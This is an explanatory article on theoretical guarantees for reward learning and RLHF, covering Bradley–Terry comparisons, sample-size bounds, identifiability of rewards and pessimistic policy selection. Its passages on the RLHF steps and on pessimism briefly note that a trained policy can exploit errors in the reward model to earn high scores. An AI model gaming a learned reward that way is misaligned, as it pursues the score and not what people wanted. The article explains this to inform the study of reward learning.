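# Sample-complexity and identifiability guarantees for reward learning and RLHF

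## Reward learning and the two questions a guarantee must answer

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do and choose. It produces a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how much someone wants it. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot write this function by hand. For example, nobody has a formula for considerate driving or a helpful answer, but people can demonstrate the driving and pick the better of two answers. The best-known use is in language models, where companies fit a reward function to human comparisons of answers and then train a chatbot to score well on it.

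Theorists have proved guarantees for these methods, usually of the form "with this much data, the learned reward is this accurate". It is easy to think these theorems prove more than they do.

### Environment, reward and policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the basic objects with the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F.

- The state is the current temperature, say 65°F.
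- The actions are "heater on" and "heater off".
- The room warms when the heater is on and cools when it is off, at a speed the thermostat cannot change.
- The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70, and 0 otherwise.

An environment consists of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states. The environment and a reward function together form a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of sequential decisions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, for example "on below 70, off otherwise". Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and searches by trial and error for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1.

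In reward learning, the reward function is not given and must be inferred from data. Suppose the person living in the room knows what is comfortable but has never written it down. An engineer could watch the resident work the heater switch for a week and look for a reward function that would make this switching a good plan. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which learns from demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Alternatively, the engineer could show the resident the temperature records of two evenings and ask which was more comfortable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from comparisons like this.

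Even here, the data may not determine which temperatures the resident likes. A resident who is happy anywhere from 68 to 72 degrees might use the switch in exactly the same way as one who is happy only from 69 to 71.

### The steps of RLHF

For a language model, the prompt is the state and a complete answer is a single action. The answer does not determine the next prompt, so most of the environment can be ignored. Theorists call this problem a contextual bandit. Before RLHF begins, developers fine-tune the model on well-written example answers so that it responds to questions. RLHF then has three steps.

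1. Collect comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Fit a reward. A second network, usually the same language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, learns to score the chosen answers above the rejected ones.
3. Train a policy on it. Reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from where it started.

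OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022. According to Lambert, it used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this sequence as standard, counting the preparatory fine-tuning as a separate stage. RLHF is now one of several components of training. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where nobody has to infer a reward from human choices.

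Without the penalty in step 3, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Training searches for high scores, and a score can be high because the reward model is wrong. So a small average error in the fitted reward does not by itself make the trained policy good.

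One popular variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly. The questions below still apply, because DPO keeps the same assumption about how people choose.

### How scores become choices

Step 2 needs that assumption, since people report choices and not numbers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It sets the probability that a person chooses A over B at

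P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When the reward difference is 0, a person chooses A with probability 50%. The probability rises to 88% at a difference of 2 and 99.3% at a difference of 5. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of choosing A by e, about 2.7. People in this model make mistakes mostly when the options have similar rewards.

The usual way to fit the reward is maximum likelihood, which selects the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. If people pick A over B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the maximum likelihood estimate of r(A) − r(B) is ln(75/25), about 1.1, because the model gives A a 75% chance at that difference.

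A language model has far too many possible answers to estimate a separate reward for each, so the theory usually assumes some structure in the reward. Let φ(x, y) be a list of features of prompt x and answer y, taken from inside the network. This list has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, according to Liu and colleagues' figures. Let the reward be a weighted sum of the features, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). Learning the reward then means learning the weights θ, called the reward parameters, by ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

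### The form of the guarantee

Most of the theorems have the same form: given an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, if the number of observations n is at least some N(ε, δ), then the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, and the number of observations needed is the sample complexity. The δ is unavoidable because a random sample can always be unrepresentative.

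The idea goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which studies programs that learn to recognise a concept from examples. Valiant called a class of concepts learnable if an algorithm could, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, find a rule that misses at most a fraction 1/h of the concept's examples. The algorithm's running time also had to be polynomial in h and the size of the problem. The parameter h sets both the accuracy and the confidence. Valiant noted that two parameters would be more precise, and later writers use two.

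Valiant's illustration is an urn with a great many marbles of S different kinds. With probability above 99%, 2h(S + ln h) draws, where h = 100, are enough to see every kind except rare ones that together make up less than 1% of the urn. For ten kinds, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever their proportions.

The guarantee in the urn example depends on two assumptions. The marbles one cares about later must come from the same urn as the sample, and the urn must contain only ten kinds of marble. If it held ten thousand kinds, 2,900 draws could not show them all. In general, the data must come from a fixed distribution, and the true answer must lie inside the class of answers that the method considers. *Foundations for Machine Learning* (Stefanus, 2018) includes both conditions in the modern textbook definition, which requires independent samples from one distribution and a "realizable" target.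 Learning theory also has versions without realizability, but they guarantee only an answer nearly as good as the best one in the class.

Guarantees for reward learning rely on both premises and add one about how people choose. For instance, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the prompts come from a fixed distribution, that the true reward is exactly linear in known features, and that people choose between two answers as the Bradley–Terry model describes. These assumptions may not hold for a real chatbot. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) warns practitioners that applying a bound for linear models to the features of an arbitrary deep network can lead to misplaced confidence.

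### 738 comparisons, and what they leave open

A person choosing between two answers, A and B, picks A with probability p. We collect n independent comparisons and record the share in which A wins. How large must n be for that share to lie within 0.05 of p, with 95% confidence?

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its expected value, settles this. In the two-sided form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, and with each comparison counting as 1 or 0, the probability of missing by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

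n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ln(40)/0.005, which rounds up to 738 comparisons. Cutting the failure probability tenfold, to 0.005, raises the number only to 1,199, whereas halving the error to 0.025 raises it to 2,952.

An accurate estimate of p does not always give an accurate estimate of the reward difference. If A wins half the time in the sample, p lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and under Bradley–Terry the reward difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which is a fairly narrow range. If A wins 95% of the time, p lies between 0.90 and 1, and the difference could be anything from 2.2 up. A near-unanimous vote is therefore good evidence of which answer people prefer, but poor evidence of how much better they find it. When a theorem bounds "the error", it helps to check whether that means the error in p or in the reward difference.

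All of this concerns sample complexity, where more data always helps. But even if unlimited data gave us p exactly, say 88%, the Bradley–Terry formula would determine only the difference between the rewards, r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)) ≈ 2. The rewards could be 1 and −1, 101 and 99, or −50 and −52. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change any choice probability, so no number of comparisons can distinguish these cases.

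A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Here, only the difference between the two rewards is identifiable. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward function partially identifiable when several candidates fit the data equally well even with infinite data.

The missing constant often does not matter. If the goal is only to pick the better of A and B, scores of 1 and −1 lead to the same choice as scores of 101 and 99. But the constant matters to a developer who wants the system to decline when every available answer is bad, because the developer cannot tell from the comparisons whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible. Since people normally compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can also have its own unknown constant, which makes scores for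 different prompts incomparable.

In tasks with many steps, the constant can change which policy is best. In another of Lambert's examples, a cart balances a pole and gets a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays upright, and the episode ends when the pole falls. If people compare video clips of equal length, subtracting 2 from the reward at every step lowers both clips' totals by the same amount, so the altered reward fits the comparisons just as well. But each step of balancing now gives a reward of -1, so the best policy is to drop the pole as fast as possible. Under a general condition from Skalse and colleagues, such ambiguity is harmless when any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in the intended use.

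### What the theorem recovers

Theorems about reward learning also differ in what they set out to recover, and their titles and abstracts do not always make this plain.

Some guarantees bound the error in the reward parameters θ. Such a bound makes sense only if the parameters are identifiable, which authors often ensure by convention. Zhu and colleagues, for example, restrict θ to vectors whose entries sum to zero. This restriction picks one representative from a family of equivalent rewards and adds no information about people.

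Other theorems bound how much true reward is lost by using the learned policy instead of the best one. Such a bound can hold even when the true reward remains unknown. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an early example. Its algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but the policy it learns performs close to the expert's under that reward. This is enough for someone who wants a car that drives like a good driver, but less useful for someone who plans to reuse the learned reward in a new setting, where the expert gave no demonstrations.

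Readers outside the field tend to hope for a third thing, recovery of what people value. The "true reward" in these theorems is by definition whatever function generates the choices through the assumed model. The theorems don't address whether that function is what people value or would endorse on reflection. They also don't settle whose values are meant. Suppose the 738 comparisons come from 738 different people picked at random. Hoeffding's inequality applies as before, but a result of 50% may mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the population firmly prefers A and the other half B. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical problem with such mixed data. The target could be an average utility, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or some robust aggregate, and someone must choose it before a sample-size bound can apply.

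The first question about a theorem is identifiability, or whether the data can distinguish one reward from another, because if they can't, no sample size will help. The second is how many observations the method needs and what kind of error the bound controls. A guarantee that passes both checks can still fail because of misspecification, which occurs when people don't choose the way the method assumes.

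## Working out which rewards the data can tell apart

The classic result is a theorem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that describes every reward function under which an observed policy is optimal. It assumes that the observer knows the environment exactly, sees what the expert would do in every state, and correctly believes that the expert acts optimally. There is no sampling error, so the theorem concerns only identifiability.

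### Ng and Russell's condition

In an environment with finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the state, a vector R lists the reward for each state. For each action a, a matrix P_a gives the probability of moving from each state (row) to each state (column). We can number the actions separately in each state and give the expert's choice the number 1, so we can assume without loss of generality that the expert takes action a1 everywhere.

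1. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the expert collects from state s onwards. It equals the reward in s plus γ times the average V of the next state, so V = R + γP_a1 V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. A policy is optimal exactly when nobody could gain by deviating from it for one step and then returning to it. The reward in the current state is the same whichever action the expert takes, so only the next state matters. As the lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out, always taking a1 is therefore optimal exactly when P_a1 V ≥ P_a V for every other action a.
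3. Substituting the formula for V gives the theorem:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The inequality must hold in every row, that is, in every state. The rewards that pass make up the feasible reward set.

R = 0 always satisfies the condition, because the left side is then zero. So does any reward that is the same in every state, since all policies then earn the same. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent who is indifferent to everything may behave like any other agent. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore misread some agents who do have preferences.

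### Three states and two rewards

Suppose there are three states and three actions, and action i leads to state i from any state. The expert always goes to state 1, so V(s) = R(s) + γV(1). The γV(1) terms cancel when we subtract one state's value from another's, so V(1) − V(2) = R1 − R2. The theorem's condition reduces to R1 ≥ R2 and R1 ≥ R3.

The rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0) are both consistent with the expert's behavior. Under the first, state 2 is almost as good as state 1, and under the second, it is almost as bad as state 3. The expert goes to state 1 either way, so watching for longer would not tell us which reward is correct.

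The two rewards lead to different choices if the direct way to state 1 is blocked for one step and the expert must choose between state 2 for certain and a fair lottery between states 1 and 3. The lottery is worth 0.5 under both rewards, so an expert with reward (1, 0.9, 0) takes state 2, and an expert with reward (1, 0.1, 0) takes the lottery. Someone who had inferred the wrong one of these rewards would have predicted the earlier behaviour perfectly but would mispredict this choice.

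An error-free ranking of the three states does not help, because the order is 1, 2, 3 under both rewards. Rankings of longer paths can help. With γ = 0.9, two steps in state 2 are worth 1.71 under (1, 0.9, 0) and 0.19 under (1, 0.1, 0), while a step in state 1 followed by one in state 3 is worth 1 under both, so the expert's ranking of these two paths depends on which reward is the true one.

A judge who makes mistakes can tell us more about the reward than one who makes none. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, state 1 beats state 2 in 52.5% of comparisons under (1, 0.9, 0) and in 71.1% under (1, 0.1, 0). With enough comparisons, we can tell these frequencies apart. This works only because the model ties the rate of mistakes to the difference in reward between the two states. If the judge made mistakes in 10% of comparisons regardless of that difference, state 1 would win 90% of the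 time under both rewards.

The scale of the noise matters too. A judge who sees a gap of 0.9 but is nine times as noisy would also choose state 1 in 52.5% of comparisons. If the assumed shape of the noise is right, also comparing state 2 with state 3 would resolve this ambiguity, since the ratio of the two gaps does not depend on the scale.

### Picking one reward by a rule of thumb

Ng and Russell called the surplus of candidate rewards "degeneracy" and proposed a heuristic for choosing among them. According to The Gradient's introduction *Learning from humans*, the chosen reward should make the expert's action beat the next-best action by the largest possible margin, and it should be small, ideally zero in most states. As Amin and Singh write it out, the heuristic is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. It maximizes the sum of the margins over all states minus a penalty, λ times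 the sum of the absolute rewards. A cap on each reward keeps the margins finite.

In the three-state example, the margin in every state is R1 minus the larger of R2 and R3. With rewards capped between −1 and 1, the program returns (1, −1, −1) if λ is below 1.5, (1, 0, 0) if λ is between 1.5 and 3, and (0, 0, 0) if λ is above 3. It gives states 2 and 3 the same reward for every λ, so it can never return (1, 0.9, 0) or (1, 0.1, 0), even if one of them is the true reward. The heuristic returns a reward that explains the behaviour, but the details of that reward come from the tie-breaking rule and are not evidence about the expert.

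Amin and Singh tested the heuristic on a simulated agent in a 10-by-10 grid where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They ran it in 100 random mazes with ten values of λ. Even with the best combination of maze and λ, the estimated reward for at least one square was off by more than 5.

### What each kind of data determines

Skalse and colleagues work out, for many kinds of data, which changes to the reward would not change the data, even if there were an unlimited amount of it. They allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state.

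| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
| --- | --- |
| The policy of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths from a starting state | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; changes to transitions that no such path can reach |
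| Noisy comparisons of path fragments of any length | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Error-free comparisons of path fragments | Changes of scale and to impossible transitions; in some environments, much more |

The optimal expert in the table takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so any action it never takes must be worse. This excludes R = 0 unless the expert takes every action. A noisily rational expert chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the actions' value. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the total reward of each path. The results for noisily rational experts and noisy comparisons assume that the observer knows the noise level.

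Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum of rewards along a path, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so over an infinite path only −Φ of the starting state remains. The total discounted reward of every plan from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves the best plan unchanged.

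For instance, if Φ is 5 at state 2 and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9, then arriving in state 2 from elsewhere adds 4.5 to the reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 5, which is equivalent to subtracting 4.5 at the time of arrival. The altered reward makes it look as if the expert strongly prefers arriving in state 2, yet the total discounted reward of every plan that starts in state 1 is unchanged. This is a problem for anyone trying to learn what a person wants by reading the reward function. If the potential is the same in every state of a task that never ends, potential shaping just adds a constant to the reward at every step.

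Comparing fragments removes this ambiguity because some of the comparisons are between one step and no step. How often people prefer the step to nothing gives its reward directly, including the constant. But people may not be able to answer such a question about, say, one second of driving.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. Skalse and colleagues show that nearly all of these data sources are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. In the three-state example, the learner goes to state 1 under either candidate reward. The main exception is error-free comparisons in environments that involve chance, because the order of outcomes isn't enough to determine which gambles are worth taking.

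But in practice, reinforcement learning often fails to find an optimal policy, and then the ranking of suboptimal policies matters. A learner that cannot reach state 1 will choose differently under the rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0).

### When the environment changes

The problem is worse if the learned reward will be used in a different environment. Suppose that an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability, and that the true reward is 1 in either case. The expert's policy depends only on the average reward, so a reward of −504 for A and 506 for B explains the policy equally well. If the probabilities change to 60% for A and 40% for B, the true average is still 1, but the average under the learned reward is −100.

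Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues concerns states and actions whose transition probabilities change in a new environment. Whatever average rewards we choose for them there, some reward function has those averages and still fits the old data perfectly. The theorem covers any data that can be computed from action values, including the policies of optimal and noisily rational experts. With such data, a guarantee about the old environment does not by itself carry over to the new one.

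The theorem applies only if rewards can vary with the next state and have no size limit. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, there is nothing to move between A and B, so the construction fails. If the rewards in the example had to stay between −10 and 10, the average in the new environment could fall no lower than −0.8.

Transfer can still fail when rewards cannot depend on the next state. The rewards in the three-state example depend only on the current state, and the lottery still revealed the difference between them. An optimal expert's behaviour shows which state is best but not how much worse the others are.

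Noisy comparisons of whole paths can tell more rewards apart, at least in theory. The judge sees whether A or B happened, so shifting reward between them would change the comparisons. The data still can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities. Nor can the data determine rewards for transitions that were unreachable in the old environment.

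### Learning from more than one environment or expert

As the lottery suggests, one remedy is to watch the expert in more than one environment. Amin and Singh prove that if the expert is optimal and the experimenter can redesign the environment at will, the experimenter can recover any non-constant reward to within ε, apart from its scale and an added constant. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the expert choices between pairs of states. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a lottery over the best and worst, adjusting the odds by binary search until the expert is nearly indifferent. The searches run in parallel, so the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states.

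Amin and Singh call such control over the environment unrealistic. When only a fixed set of environments is available, they suggest always choosing the one expected to rule out the most candidate rewards, but some ambiguity may remain even after all of them have been used.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies a noisily optimal expert whose reward depends on state and action. With three states and three actions, there are nine unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives only six independent numbers. The three missing numbers correspond to the values of being in each state, which the observer can set arbitrarily and still find a reward that fits. This is because the expert's behaviour depends on both immediate reward and expected future reward, and one policy is not enough to separate them.

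Observing a second expert with the same reward can separate rewards that the first expert's policy can't tell apart, if the second expert has a different discount factor or faces different transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant when the experts' decision problems are "value-distinguishing". This is a condition on a system of linear equations, and it holds when the difference between the experts changes the future consequences of actions enough.

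The three-state environment meets the condition for any two different discount factors, but errors in the estimated policies grow roughly in proportion to one over the difference between the factors. That value is 2.5 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and 100 for 0.90 and 0.89.

One environment can be enough to tell apart rewards that depend only on the state. In the three-state example, with γ = 0.9 and a noise level of 1, an expert with reward (1, 0.9, 0) goes to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 43%, 39% and 18%. With reward (1, 0.1, 0), the probabilities are 54%, 24% and 22%. No amount of optimal behaviour could distinguish these two rewards, but the choices of an expert who makes mistakes of a known kind can.

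All these results assume that the observer knows the noise level, the discount factors and the transition probabilities, and that the experts share one reward. The argument fails if the experts have different rewards, even if each fits the noise model perfectly.

### Estimating the whole set

Without a second environment or a trusted model of mistakes, one can still aim to learn the feasible reward set itself. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many observations this takes. They consider tasks of H steps with S states, A actions and rewards between −1 and 1, and a learner who can test any action in any state. The estimate is accurate to ε if every reward in the true set lies within ε of one in the estimated set, and the other way round. In the worst case, any method that achieves this with probability 1 −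 δ needs on the order of

(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S)

samples. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³. Simply testing every action equally often achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors.

Most of this effort goes into learning the environment, and the main result is proved for a known expert policy. To determine which rewards make the expert's action best, the learner must find out where all the other actions lead.

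The formula is useful for judging how the required number of samples grows, but it is a poor guide to the number itself. For 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the explicit lower bound of Metelli and colleagues is about 25,000 samples, and their upper bound is about 7 billion.

The guarantee also depends on which rewards are allowed. If rewards may depend only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's theorem, a tiny estimation error can move the whole feasible set. In one of the paper's examples, the expert's action leads to a particular state with probability just above one half. An estimate just below one half shifts the feasible set by at least 1, on a scale from −1 to 1.

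More data makes the estimate of the set more accurate but does not narrow the set to a single reward. In the three-state example, we know the environment and the policy exactly, so there is no estimation error, yet the set still contains (1, 0.9, 0), (1, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A developer who needs one reward must still choose from the set, and Metelli and colleagues leave open what their guarantee implies for a reward chosen by a particular rule.

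Another weakness of the feasible set is that a single observation can change it completely. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The only unknown is how much better or worse action 1 is than action 2, and this difference is the same in every state. If the expert takes action 1 everywhere, any non-negative difference is feasible. If the expert takes action 2 in just one state out of a million, only a difference of zero is feasible. A learner must therefore check every state, which is hopeless when there are very many.

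They propose grading rewards instead of passing or failing them. The grade is how much the expert would lose, under the proposed reward, by following the observed policy instead of the best one. Suppose someone eats a muffin when cake and soup were also available. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup fails the strict test, but the loss is only 0.01. If the reward for the muffin were 0 instead, the loss would be 1. In the example with a million states, one deviation changes the loss by at most a millionth if all states are equally likely.

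The algorithm of Lazzati and colleagues explores the environment, estimates the loss for any given reward, and accepts the reward if the estimate is below a chosen threshold. When the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, the algorithm needs an amount of exploration on the order of (H⁵d/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)). This amount does not depend on the number of states, which makes large problems manageable.

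The drawback of reward compatibility is that it accepts more rewards than the feasible set contains. Every reward in the feasible set has zero loss and is still accepted, including the reward that is zero everywhere, but so are rewards with a small loss. Reward compatibility makes it easier to find out which rewards fit the behaviour, but it still doesn't help choose between (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0).

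## Working out how many comparisons are enough

With unlimited comparisons and a correct Bradley–Terry model, the reward differences between answers are identifiable. But a developer has only a finite dataset, often collected before anyone decided how to use it. The guarantees that Zhu and colleagues work out for such a dataset depend on which comparisons it contains as well as how many.

The analysis uses the linear reward described earlier, θ*·φ, where φ is a vector of d features and θ* is the vector of true weights. The feature vector has length at most L, and the weight vector has length at most B. For the i-th of n comparisons, let x_i be the features of the first answer minus those of the second. The probability that a person prefers the first answer follows the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of θ*·x_i. The features stay fixed, so the method learns only the last layer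 of the network, whereas InstructGPT's developers trained the rest of the reward model too.

### The error bound

Suppose maximum likelihood gives the estimate θ̂, so the error is Δ = θ̂ − θ*. Zhu and colleagues measure its size by

‖Δ‖_D = the square root of the average of (Δ·x_i)² over the n comparisons.

This is the typical error in the predicted reward difference for the pairs that people actually compared. Lemma 3.1 bounds it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

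‖Δ‖_D ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is an unspecified constant and γ depends on the range of the rewards. (The full version has a small extra term for datasets that leave some direction of feature space untouched.) The proof has three steps.

1. The loss that maximum likelihood minimises is curved. Its second derivative in a direction v is the average of p_i(1 − p_i)(v·x_i)², where p_i is the predicted probability of the i-th choice. If γ is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take, the curvature is at least γ‖v‖_D².
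2. At the true weights, the slope of the loss is an average of n terms, each of which is x_i times the gap between the predicted probability and the actual choice. The true weights predict the right probabilities, so these gaps average out to zero. With high probability the slope is at most of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n).
3. The estimate fits the data at least as well as the true weights do. Moving away from the true weights gains at most the slope times the distance, and the curvature costs about γ times the distance squared. The estimate therefore can't be further away than roughly the slope divided by γ.

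The bound covers only the directions in which the compared answers differed. If the compared answers never differed in a feature, an error in that feature's weight adds nothing to ‖Δ‖_D, however large the error is.

### The price of a wide reward range

The proof gives γ = 1/(2 + exp(−2LB) + exp(2LB)), where 2LB is the largest possible reward difference. The number of comparisons needed for a given error grows with 1/γ². The lemma as printed has LB rather than 2LB in the exponents, which understates this number.

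| Largest reward difference | Chance that the better answer wins | 1/γ | 1/γ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million |

This is because the choice probability hardly changes with the reward when one answer nearly always wins. A 95% vote was poor evidence about the size of a reward difference for the same reason.

The last column is pessimistic because the proof treats every comparison as the most lopsided one possible. Zhu and colleagues' formula for the estimate's limiting variance implies that, in large samples, the number of comparisons needed is at most proportional to 1/γ, though 1/γ also grows exponentially.

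These bounds are a poor guide to how many comparisons to collect. With 4,096 features, a largest difference of 5, a target error of 0.1 and C = 1, the lemma requires about 9 billion comparisons and the large-sample version about 60 million, compared with InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts. Real features probably vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions, but we can't work out how many from the lemma.

### One unlucky comparison

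A small ‖Δ‖_D does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has one prompt and four answers, or actions. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Action | Features | True reward | Typical estimate if a2 beats a3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.4 |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of a1 with a2, which determine the second weight accurately. The only data on the first weight is a single comparison of a2 with a3. The worse action, a2, has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the maximum likelihood estimate of the first weight is as large as the limit on θ allows (here B = 2). This is about 1.4, while the true value is −1. A greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated reward, then picks a1 or a2 and gets a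 reward at least 1 lower than a4's.

Making n larger doesn't help, since the extra comparisons are all between a1 and a2. The expected loss settles at about 0.27, above the theorem's lower bound of 0.1. The estimate still converges as measured by ‖Δ‖_D, because the error of about 2.4 in the first weight affects only one of the n comparisons. That error adds 2.4/√n to ‖Δ‖_D, or 0.024 when n is 10,000.

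The example is artificial in that the share of comparisons between a2 and a3 shrinks to zero as n grows. If it stayed at even 1%, the estimate would eventually become accurate. But a chatbot has so many possible answers that some kinds will always have been compared only once or never, and training favours answers whose scores are too high.

### Pessimism

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analyse is pessimism.

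1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Collect all weights θ whose distance from θ̂, measured as above, is within the lemma's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights are among them.
3. Score each policy by the lowest expected reward that any of these weights gives it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The score in step 3 equals the estimated reward minus a penalty. The penalty is the lemma's bound multiplied by a coverage term, which is the largest possible ratio between the error in the policy's reward and ‖Δ‖_D. A large coverage term means the comparisons cover the policy poorly.

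In the four-action example, the coverage term is about 1 for a4 and about √n for a1 and a2. The penalty for a4 therefore shrinks as n grows, while the penalties for a1 and a2 stay large. The reward of a3 is known to be 0 because all its features are 0. The pessimistic policy ends up choosing between a3 and a4, so it loses at most 0.1, and eventually nothing. Nobody compared a4 with anything, but it differs from a3 in the same feature in which a1 differs from a2, so under the linear model, comparisons between a1 and a2 also provide evidence about a4.

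Pessimism works because, with probability 1 − δ, no policy's score exceeds its true reward. The chosen policy's true reward is at least its score, which is at least the score of the best policy. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the method underrates the best policy. This gives Theorem 3.2:

loss ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) × (coverage term of the best policy).

The data need to cover only the best policy well, whereas a greedy method is safe only if the data cover every policy it might pick. If they cover the best policy poorly, the same bound holds relative to any other policy that they cover well.

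Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the method must measure rewards relative to a reference point. Otherwise, the unknown constant added to all rewards could make every policy look badly covered by the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb.

They also prove that no method can improve on the upper bound's dependence on d, n and Λ in the worst case. For any method, there is a problem with a coverage term of at most Λ where the loss is at least of order Λ√(d/n). The hard problems in the proof all have small rewards, so the proof doesn't show that the exponential factor is unavoidable.

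In simulations of the four-action example, with n from 10 to 500 and 100 repeats at each size, the estimation error shrank as n grew, but the greedy policy stayed bad. The pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

### Rankings, long clips and demonstrations

Labellers often rank K answers at once. Zhu and colleagues assume the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best answer with probability proportional to exp(reward), then the best of the rest, and so on. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted those as separate comparisons. This converges to the right weights but ignores that the pairs come from one ranking. Maximising the likelihood of the whole ranking is more efficient in large samples. In simulations with three features, it had a smaller error for K = 4, and its advantage was larger for K = 9. Its finite-sample bound is worse, with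 an extra factor of K⁴, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof.

In theory, learning from longer clips of behaviour takes more comparisons, because Bradley–Terry applies to total rewards, whose range grows with the length of the clip. If two clips can differ by 1 at each step, ten steps give a difference of 10 and the factor of 485 million. Comparisons of whole paths can distinguish more rewards than demonstrations can, but the guarantee may require far more comparisons.

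The same technique gives a bound for maximum-entropy IRL, where an expert picks a whole trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) with probability proportional to exp(total reward). Each demonstration is like choosing one winner from all possible trajectories, and the bound on the number of demonstrations grows with the square of the number of possible trajectories. With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 trajectories, so the bound includes a factor of about a million.

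### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, show that developers can avoid the exponential factor if they collect new comparisons during training. Some researchers had conjectured that the factor might be unavoidable.

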